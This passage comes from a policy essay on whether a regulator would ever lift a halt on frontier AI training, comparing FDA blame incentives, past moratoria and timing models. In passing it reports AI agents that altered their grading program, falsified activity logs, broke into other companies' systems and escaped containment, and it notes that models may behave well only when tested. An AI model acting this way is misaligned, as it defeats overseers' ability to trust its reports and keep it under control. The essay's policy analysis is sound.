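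Blame asymmetry may partly explain why the ban on supersonic flight over land lasted. Residents would have known whom to call about a boom, while people who might have crossed the country in half the time did not know what they were missing. But for most of the time it was in force, the ban had few serious opponents. Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to fly for long, belonged to British and French airlines that used it mainly across the Atlantic and retired it in 2003. Even an official who cared nothing for blame would have had little reason to spend years rewriting the rule for aircraft that nobody was building. The ban was part of the reason nobody was building them, which made the loss hard to see, as it is with drugs that companies never develop.

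### Bans that experts did not keep

People often cite Germany's nuclear moratorium as a warning that temporary halts become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government took the country's oldest reactors offline for three months while experts reviewed the safety of all German plants. The Reactor Safety Commission, a group of technical advisers, reported in May that the plants were fairly robust and better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts, and it did not call for them to close.

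The government asked a second commission, which included churchmen and politicians as well as scientists, to consider the ethics of energy. It recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and Parliament approved this by 513 votes to 79 on 30 June. The oldest reactors never restarted, and the country's last three closed in April 2023. The experts with the most technical knowledge had produced findings that would have supported a restart, but elected politicians, who had seen the polls and lost a state election in March, decided against it. Fear of blame may have influenced the politicians, but these experts did not refuse to lift the halt.

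*Pause For Thought*, an essay on proposals to pause AI, reports that the writer Matthew Barnett has cited the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and bans on genetic engineering as temporary halts that became permanent. Governments agreed to the test ban by treaty. In the United States, Congress, rather than the FDA, has blocked trials that would start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, using a clause it renews every year.

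*Pause For Thought* cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an expert body that never gave approval, and says it prevented any nuclear plants from being built in the United States between 1975 and 2023. That is wrong as stated. The commission gave the Palo Verde plant in Arizona a construction permit in 1976, and the plant was producing power ten years later. There was a long gap in permits for new reactors after 1978, but electricity demand had slowed and utilities were cancelling reactors they had already ordered. The commission probably deserves some of the blame because its rules made reactors more expensive, but it did not have a queue of finished applications that it refused to approve.

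That leaves implants and supersonic flight as the long halts that experts had the power to lift. They eventually lifted the halt on implants and, under orders, have proposed lifting the one on supersonic flight.

### Why some halts ended sooner

In each of these cases, officials changed what they permitted, and nobody proved that the halted product or activity was safe. Boeing altered the plane, the vaccine got a warning, biologists worked behind better containment, and supersonic pilots will have to keep their sonic booms from reaching the ground. A safer product or conditions that limit the harm might satisfy a very cautious official even when more tests of the same kind never could.

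The halts that ended quickly also tended to have someone waiting with a specific request. Boeing had a repaired aircraft and billions of dollars at stake. Drug companies have a trial to run and investors to reassure. For much of the time that implants and supersonic flight were restricted, no manufacturer had a product ready for the agency to approve, perhaps partly because of the restrictions themselves.

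The availability of alternatives seems to explain only part of why some halts lasted longer than others. Women could choose another kind of implant and travellers could take a slower plane, which must have reduced the pressure on the FDA and the FAA to lift their restrictions. But Americans also had two other covid vaccines to choose from in April 2021, and the pause on the third lasted only ten days. Deadlines don't distinguish the halts that ended from those that didn't, either. The 737 MAX returned to service without one, Germany's oldest reactors stayed shut after theirs passed, and the FAA was seven months past the president's deadline before it had published a proposal.

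Officials could also reimpose restrictions after lifting these halts, and they sometimes did. In May 2022 the FDA limited Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another one. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, the FAA grounded that model again and let it fly within three weeks. Officials have much less to fear from lifting a halt if they know they can stop a mistake within days.

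## Would a body controlling AI resumption refuse to lift a halt?

Regulators can ground an airliner again or suspend a vaccine, but they may not be able to take back a trained AI model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a drug that fails in testing usually stays on the shelf, and few people are likely to seize it for another use. Thieves could copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and rivals could build something similar. A mistaken decision to resume training could therefore be harder to undo than most mistaken drug approvals. That would justify some caution even in a resumption body with no fear of blame, but it doesn't settle whether the body would face the FDA's incentives (premise 5) or would never lift a halt (premise 6).

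### The conditions in existing proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives two conditions for lifting the prohibition. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support going ahead.

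A consensus could take a long time to form. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Many of them would have to change their minds before there was a broad consensus, and the statement doesn't specify how much dissent is acceptable. But a consensus would also give officials some protection, because critics could hardly put all the blame on the person who signed the order if most of the field had endorsed resumption.

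Under the second condition, experts could be satisfied and still have to wait for the public. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that answer, but other pollsters have found similar unease. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of US adults held that view in October 2026, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Both polls were taken during rapid progress, and people might feel differently ten years into a halt.

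Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a different test, which would keep frontier AI halted until the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without a catastrophe. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers extinction a likely result of the present course of AI development. They expect reaching that confidence to take years or decades, and say that researchers lack even a theoretical roadmap for it. In the meantime, the range of permitted AI work would grow as understanding improved.

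The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is more specific. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Governments might lift the ban once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had succeeded for several years. They might also require a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build it. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each condition would give a reluctant official another reason to refuse to lift the ban.

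However, none of these proposals clearly gives an independent expert body the final decision. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify who would judge whether there is a consensus. Under the draft agreement, an Executive Council would govern the halt, with the United States and China as its first members. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing a limit on computing power, but the governments would have to accept them. Finke thinks an organisation that decided alone might set conditions that were too lax or too strict.

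Finke also considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval would relax the limit, and expects governments to dislike the idea. A government might care more about unemployment than the experts did, or be more or less willing to take risks. Countries would be less likely to join an agreement if they expected the council's judgment to bind them. If Finke is right, a body that could keep a worldwide halt going against the wishes of the major powers is unlikely to exist. Such a body seems more plausible within one country, where a legislature could create it.

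Past treaties offer little guidance on conditions for lifting a halt. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none had criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most instead have rules for how a country can leave. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because its government wanted missile defences, and no panel had to certify that such defences had become safe.

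### What evidence could satisfy them

The most demanding evidence would be a mathematical proof. Finke describes a research programme that would extract the algorithms a model has learned and prove that they meet a safety requirement. Many people in AI treat this as unachievable. Another programme would list all the concepts a model uses and explain its outputs in terms of them. Finke thinks either could become a condition for lifting the halt, but neither has yet produced a standard a regulator could apply.

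Testing is more practical, but a pass can be misleading, as one of Finke's examples shows. Paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. They succeeded in many of the cases, but no tester succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days, which would have embarrassed a body that had relied on the first result.

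In the earlier example, officials could never reach a very high bar if their tests missed some dangers entirely. The same may be true of AI, because a capable system might behave well when it recognises a test. Carpenter and Ezell raised this possibility in 2024, and events have since made it less speculative. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, between May and July 2026. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, altered the program grading them and falsified their own activity logs. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. More tests of the same kind would not have helped much if the agents could tamper with the results.

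A halt on training would also create a problem that drug companies don't have. The FDA lets a company try an unapproved drug on people to learn whether it works, but a halt would forbid anyone to build the system that needs testing. Developers could still experiment on smaller systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold and used smaller runs to look for evidence of good behaviour. But somebody then has to judge whether a larger system will behave like the smaller ones. A resumption body that wanted direct evidence about the larger system would have to lift at least part of the halt to get it.

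This is probably the best argument for premise 6. It requires only that officials insist on evidence that the halt prevents anyone from producing, even if they aren't especially afraid of blame. The argument is weaker if the exit conditions concern methods rather than a finished model. For example, if the condition were a record of solving alignment problems, researchers could build that record on systems the halt permits.

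### Matthew Barnett's argument

In a 2023 debate that *Pause For Thought* summarises, the writer Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) made the fullest case that a pause might never end. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, though they need not last forever.

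Barnett saw three ways this could happen. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, extend a pause meant to be temporary, or regulate so strictly that the effect was the same. Only the last clearly resembles the FDA, so his estimate doesn't measure how often an expert body would refuse. The range is also wide and based on his judgment rather than a calculation.

One of Barnett's reasons was that he saw no way to strictly prove that a new AI system wasn't hiding its intentions even under close examination, which is the danger that worries many people most. He thought developers would fail such a standard for at least six months, and perhaps for decades or centuries, unless researchers made a breakthrough in understanding how AI models work internally. That seems right if governments demand strict proof. But "justified confidence" and scientific consensus are both weaker standards,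 and the FDA doesn't require strict proof that a drug is safe either.

His other main reason is that resumption could become more alarming the longer a halt lasted. Chips would keep improving, and researchers would keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same chips. The first developers to resume could use all that progress at once, so AI might improve very suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a five-year halt, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. Officials who foresaw the jump might keep extending the halt, which would make the jump larger.

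In the threshold formula, waiting would raise *A*, the loss from a mistaken approval. If *A* rose from 100 to 400 while *D*, the loss from delay, stayed at 10, the odds of safety that society should require would rise from 10:1 to 40:1. In the earlier example each successful test doubled the odds of safety, so two more successes would offset this increase. The halt would become permanent only if the danger of resuming kept growing faster than the evidence of safety.

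The growth in danger also depends on the rules of the halt. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on AI algorithms, partly to stop training from becoming cheaper, and monitoring large collections of chips. Governments could also raise a limit on computing power gradually, as Finke imagines, instead of letting developers use all the computing power they had at once.

Cheaper training would also make a halt harder to enforce. Barnett thought that keeping one in place for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, because almost anybody could eventually afford to train advanced AI. He was uncertain about this, but it limits how far his argument can show that a halt would never end. A resumption body might refuse to lift the halt for as long as it existed, and enforcement could still fail.

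Some supporters of a pause reply that it only sets a default, and that developers could go ahead once they had shown that a particular system was safe, much as drug companies do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, says in Hardin's press release that the proposal is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only asks for adequate safety measures. David Manheim, who favoured an FDA-like agency for AI in the 2023 debate, doubted that a restriction would survive indefinitely once everybody agreed it no longer served a purpose, but accepted that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade.

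The reply describes the law fairly, and most applicants for new drugs have eventually overcome the same default. But drug companies can run trials while they wait. The reply is only convincing if a halt leaves developers some way to produce the evidence that would end the halt. Manheim's point also assumes that people would come to agree that the danger had passed, and the members of the resumption body might be the least convinced.

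### The comparison with the FDA

The argument about blame returned to American politics in May 2026, after Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might release advanced AI models only once companies had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach approval, while AI models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months. It adds that delaying a model could hold back the whole economy, because AI is a general-purpose tool.

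Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, makes a similar case in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He quotes Henry Miller, the former FDA official, and the economist David Henderson, who wrote in 2007 that a fearful regulator will demand unnecessary tests "to provide himself with cover should anything go wrong". Marchand argues that this fear has not eased. He reports that the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, although the number of experimental drugs in testing had risen from about 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. This is weak evidence, since drugs that entered trials after 2020 may not yet be ready for a decision.

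Both pieces are about releasing finished models. A company that has spent heavily on a model and may have only about a year to sell it will complain loudly about every month of delay. A halt on training would leave no finished model to point to, so the loss would be more like the loss from drugs that companies never developed, which is the hardest kind to see.

Ezell and Carpenter, the political scientist whose model of the FDA appeared earlier, also doubt that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI, for reasons that have little to do with blame. They argue that approval works for drugs because the regulator knows what it is regulating, who is making it and roughly what could go wrong, such as liver damage, which has established measurements. They think frontier AI does not yet meet these conditions, though they stress that it might in future.

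Some of the differences would raise the standard for lifting a halt or make it harder to meet. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks passed stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI developers also disclose much less than drug companies do, so a regulator may not know which tests they ran or what they found. That has begun to change. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the heads of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access.

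Other differences between drugs and AI models would leave it unclear whether a model meets the bar. A drug is one molecule, but users can change what a released model can do by training it further or connecting it to other software. A probability that the model is safe means little unless the regulator can say which version it applies to. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility that nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to the harms, and that some harms are unforeseen. In that case, one honest official might put the probability of safety at 0.9 and another at 0.99. With a bar of 0.909, the first would refuse and the second would approve, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

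An undefined standard suits an official who fears blame, because the official can always ask for more. The FAA kept its ban on supersonic flight over land for decades partly because it could not settle what level of sonic boom was acceptable. But vagueness can also help an official under pressure to approve, because critics can't point to a standard that the decision violated. Carpenter and Ezell warn against imagining the worst possible outcome and adopting the most restrictive policy because of it. They think regulators should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

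A halt on training avoids part of the problem of definition, because it could apply to any training run above a certain number of operations, whatever the resulting model was for. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such runs are large enough for the companies supplying the computers to notice. Officials could therefore say exactly what they had stopped, though they would still have to specify what would make it safe to start again.

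### Who would press for resumption

A halt on training would hurt some of the richest companies in the world. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Companies with commitments that large, and their investors, will know what each month of waiting costs.

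They also have access to the president. In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, each spoke to him the night before or the morning of the planned signing. The draft order asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for 90 days before launch, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. If a few conversations could stop a voluntary scheme, a body controlling resumption would find it hard to ignore the same people for years.

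But those companies do not all want the same thing. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each company could slow down by itself but would fall behind if the others didn't. A halt that bound every company would remove the fear of falling behind, which is one of the main reasons to complain, though the companies would still have to pay for idle data centres.

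Armed forces and intelligence agencies may matter more than the companies, because governments listen to them about danger. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for US agencies not to have early access to advanced models, according to Görgen. In September Trump rejected the idea of "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A body that answered to such a president would have more to fear from refusing to lift a halt than from lifting it.

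The public would be harder to mobilise against a halt, because proposals such as the one by Scher and colleagues would let people keep the AI they already have. In Carpenter's model of the FDA, patients with a tolerable drug stop lobbying for a better one, and users of existing AI might do the same. The polls also suggest that many of them would be relieved by one. But anyone who uses AI at work or for medical questions has some idea of what a better model could do, whereas few American heart patients in 1970 knew what British drugs could do.

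Supervisors sometimes fail to stop a powerful industry at all. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about it for years, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Closing a large bank does immediate and visible damage, so a regulator that acts early will be blamed for it. With a resumption body, training would already have stopped, and the body could maintain the halt by doing nothing. The Credit Suisse case is therefore better evidence about whether officials would impose a halt than about whether they would end one.

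### If nobody survives to assign blame

Critics of the FDA assume that the worst approval errors bring the most blame. That assumption fails for human extinction, the danger many supporters of a halt have in mind. If resuming training killed everybody, nobody would be left to blame the officials who allowed it, so an official who cared only about blame would have no reason to consider that possibility.

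Suppose that resuming training carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a limited disaster and a 2 per cent chance of extinction. As before, society loses 100 from the limited disaster and 10 from delay, and the official feels 0.9 of the disaster loss and 0.05 of the delay loss. Society loses a million from extinction, and the official feels none of it. Permission brings expected blame of 0.001 × 90 = 0.09. Refusal is wrong 97.9 per cent of the time, so it brings expected blame of 0.979 × 0.5, or about 0.49. The official would allow the training, although society's expected loss is more than 20,000 from allowing it and less than 10 from refusing.

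If the chance of the limited disaster were 1 per cent instead, the expected blame for permission would rise to 0.9 and the official would refuse. In both cases the decision turns on the smaller danger. A body like this might spend years on whether new models would help criminals or embarrass the government, and then let through a system with a much worse fault. (The figures are again invented.)

Real officials would care about more than blame. They and their families would die in a large disaster too, and Crout's remark about having another thalidomide on his conscience suggests that some regulators dread the harm itself. The public might attack officials for taking the risk even if nothing had gone wrong yet. The same faults might also cause small disasters, like the break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, before a large one. In that case an official trying to avoid the small disasters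 would also be guarding against the large one. How well this would work depends on whether the most dangerous systems show warning signs first.

Premise 5 is therefore weaker than it looks. Fear of blame might not make officials strict enough about the outcome that matters most, although the FDA's critics say it makes them too strict. That fear could still lead them to prolong a halt because of smaller risks.

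### If every country stops

The death estimates for beta-blockers were possible because Britain had the drugs first. A worldwide halt would leave no country to compare against. Nobody could point to diseases that better AI had cured elsewhere, so any estimate of deaths caused by the delay would rely on guesses about models that did not exist. Premise 2, that delay errors are hard to see and trace, would therefore be even stronger for AI than it is for drugs.

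A halt in only one country would be different. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Americans could then see another country using what their own government had forbidden. According to *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that progress in countries outside a pause would set a deadline for lifting it. She also thought this pressure could make it hard to lift the pause gradually. She worried that the pause would end too abruptly, which is almost the reverse of premise 6.

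American critics made that comparison within weeks of the government's first limits on new models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

Even under a worldwide halt, governments might suspect each other of cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could end up weighing the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suspicion could partly substitute for a comparison country, since people who wanted to resume could point to something definite, such as an intelligence report about a hidden data centre, even though it would not show whether resuming was safe.

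A worldwide halt would best prevent a race, but it would also make what is lost by waiting hardest to see. An expert body with real authority over when to lift such a halt would come closest to what critics fear, but existing proposals for worldwide agreements leave that decision to governments.

### The stops of 2026

No independent expert body has yet had to decide whether frontier training should resume, but governments and companies stopped AI work several times in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back on 1 July, 19 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should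 Be Done* (2026) described the result as compulsory licensing in practice, although Trump's June executive order called the scheme voluntary.

This shows that officials who have stopped an AI product can let it back quickly. It is hard to learn more from the case because the rules were unclear. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for advanced models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's models came back because of new evidence or because of pressure. The order also concerned existing models that a company and its customers were waiting to get back.

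OpenAI's pauses are closer to a halt on training. After its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It let other suspended jobs restart one at a time as each met new security requirements, but kept the largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said meanwhile that it did not need to slow down, so every week of waiting risked giving a rival an advantage.

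Despite the new safeguards, on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering that was meant to keep it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access. As in most of the older halts, the people in charge changed the conditions of the work and did not wait for proof that it was safe.

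OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

The second pause matters more for premise 6. OpenAI had already resumed once and suffered another public failure within weeks, which should have made its managers more afraid of resuming again. They still resumed in less than two weeks. But they were losing money and ground to competitors while they waited, and they answered to investors who would notice. Members of a resumption body would have no such losses of their own, so they would feel the harm of delay only if someone made them feel it.

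## When a high bar is right

A body whose members lost nothing by waiting would probably keep a halt in place longer than OpenAI's managers did, but that would not show that it had waited too long. The threshold formula gives the bar that minimizes the total expected loss from both kinds of error, and strictness up to that bar is warranted. Strictness beyond it needs another explanation, which could be fear of blame.

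To apply this test, someone has to estimate the losses from approval errors and delay errors independently of the official's decisions, work out the best bar, and compare it with the bar the official used. Even rough estimates can help, because a warranted bar should fall when the people waiting are in greater danger and rise when a mistake would be harder to undo, while a defensive bar moves with the criticism the official expects.

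### The best error rate for each disease

A useless drug can pass a trial by chance, and trials are usually designed to keep that chance at 2.5 per cent. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which false-approval rate would do patients the least harm for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. For pancreatic cancer the best rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual rate. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, which is below the usual rate.

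In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measure the severity of pancreatic cancer on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. They add a year's deaths to the disability the disease caused that year, then divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gives 0.07, so a patient loses about ten times as much from the rejection of a good drug as from the approval of a useless one.

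They assume that a new drug has an even chance of working. They also count harm during the trial, since some patients take a useless drug and a longer trial delays a good one for everybody. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each of two groups. It would pass 27.9 per cent of useless drugs but miss about 1.2 per cent of the ones that work.

With *A* = 0.07 and *D* = 0.71, the threshold formula gives a bar of 0.07/0.78, or about 0.09. On these figures, patients with pancreatic cancer should get a drug that has at least a 9 per cent chance of working. If the same trial used the 2.5 per cent convention, a drug would need about an 82 per cent chance of working to pass, and the trial would reject 19 per cent of good drugs. The expected loss from wrong decisions would be about five times as large.

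Prostate cancer scores only 0.05, partly because it already has good treatments, and its bar is about 0.58. The best trial is also much larger, with 2,414 patients in each group. In a trial that large, a good drug would usually produce a clear result, so a drug that barely met the 2.5 per cent convention would have only about a 29 per cent chance of working.

In the 2015 version, the convention was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. Fear of blame doesn't explain this pattern well, because it should raise the bar for mild diseases too. A more likely cause is a rule of thumb that ignores severity. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that trial designers took such figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Officials who fear blame may still like a fixed convention, because it is hard to fault them for following it.

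The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If a new pancreatic cancer drug had a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50, the best false-approval rate would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. The calculation also uses the same figure for every drug's side effects and assumes that the approval bar doesn't affect which drugs are submitted. In Carpenter and Ting's game, a lower bar attracts weaker products. That would reduce the chance that a submitted drug works, and so justify raising the bar again somewhat. The conclusion that one rate can't suit every disease is much safer than any particular rate.

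The FDA has since issued guidance on trials whose main conclusions rest on Bayesian methods, which combine new results with earlier estimates. But the first design approach it offers is still to calibrate the trial to the Type I error rate, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

### When the loss is extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for a utilitarian who wants as much total well-being as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of other galaxies by more than 10 million years. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in what humanity could become. If people could eventually settle other galaxies, then even on his most cautious assumptions every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential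 lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years is one per cent of a billion years.

Matthew Barnett, who had forecast that a pause on AI might never end, objected to four premises of this argument:

- A future with twice the resources is twice as good.
- Replacing everybody now alive with other people would involve no significant moral loss.
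- Delay does not change how good the eventual civilisation will be.
- Benefits in the distant future count as much as benefits today.

Barnett finds none of these overwhelmingly compelling. His objection to the third is that if human values are fragile enough for AI to ruin them, a million years of cultural and biological change could ruin them too. This is a good objection to a million-year delay but a weak one to a ten-year delay.

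The fourth premise matters even for short delays. If we value everything 1 per cent less for each year it lies in the future, delaying the whole future by a year loses about 1 per cent of its value. A one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is then worth a delay of about one year instead of 10 million years. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, it is worth about ten years. Bostrom allowed for some discounting, but how long a delay his argument can justify depends almost entirely on the rate.

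If we reject the second premise and count only people now alive, speed matters much more, as Bostrom recognised in 2003. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live and that safe superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching at an extinction risk of *x* raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

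A resumption body would more often choose between now and later. Suppose it could allow training now, which would either be safe or kill everybody, or wait ten years, after which training would certainly be safe. The table applies the threshold formula to this choice and, for comparison, to Bostrom's now-or-never case.

| Who counts | What refusal means | Bar for permission | Highest acceptable risk |
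|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | No superintelligence, ever | 0.03 | 97% |
| People now alive | A ten-year wait | 0.79 | 21% |
| Everybody, with the future discounted at 1% a year | A ten-year wait | 0.90 | 10% |
| Everybody for a billion years, undiscounted | A ten-year wait | 0.99999999 | 1 in 100 million |

An official who required a 99 per cent probability of safety would be too strict in the first three rows and far too lax in the fourth. Critics who call such an official biased are therefore implicitly taking a position on whose lives count. The last row also assumes that waiting is perfectly safe. If the ten years carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction from something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, the bar in that row would fall to 0.999.

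Bostrom does not present the 97 per cent figure as a policy. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people was correct, or that it was his own view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption of a 1,400-year life. Bostrom accepts that people now alive could reasonably wait much longer if medicine seemed likely to slow ageing without superintelligence.

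### Waiting has to buy something

In the ten-year example, waiting was certain to solve the problem. Bostrom's timing model drops that assumption and lets safety work reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Another year of waiting then helps by lowering the risk, and hurts because some people die before a launch that would have saved them. These effects balance, and it is time to launch, when the risk has fallen to

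(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is today's death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table applies this to a starting risk of 50 per cent.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
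| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

In the model, the best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. When safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting adds little safety while people die, and when progress is very fast, the work is soon finished. If the risk starts above 97 per cent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

The same principle applies to humanity's survival. In Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the downside of waiting is the background risk of extinction from other causes. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of that background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

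Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, and then to slow down. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and pausing before its full release, usually for months or a few years. If he is right, a halt on training comes too early, before researchers have that system. But he assumes this burst of progress in his model, and it can happen only if developers can contain the system while they study it.

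Bostrom also describes how a halt could become permanent without anyone fearing blame. People tend to give extra weight to whatever is about to happen, so they might postpone the launch each time its date arrived. Or the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors might then be healthy enough to prefer the same. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing. A body that decides when to resume training could have that discretion, and protecting its members from blame would not prevent these delays.

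### Promising both safety and speed

All these calculations treat the rate of safety progress as known, but nobody has measured it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. Gan considers two promises that people have proposed for slowing AI development. One is a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month. The other is a deadline, which limits how many months late any stage of development may arrive, so that a rival does not overtake.

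In Gan's model, an AI company divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and doing safety research, which builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The regulator has to commit before finding out how much protection a month of that research provides.

Gan takes the numbers for his main example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The deadline gives the company 12 more months, for a total of 30.

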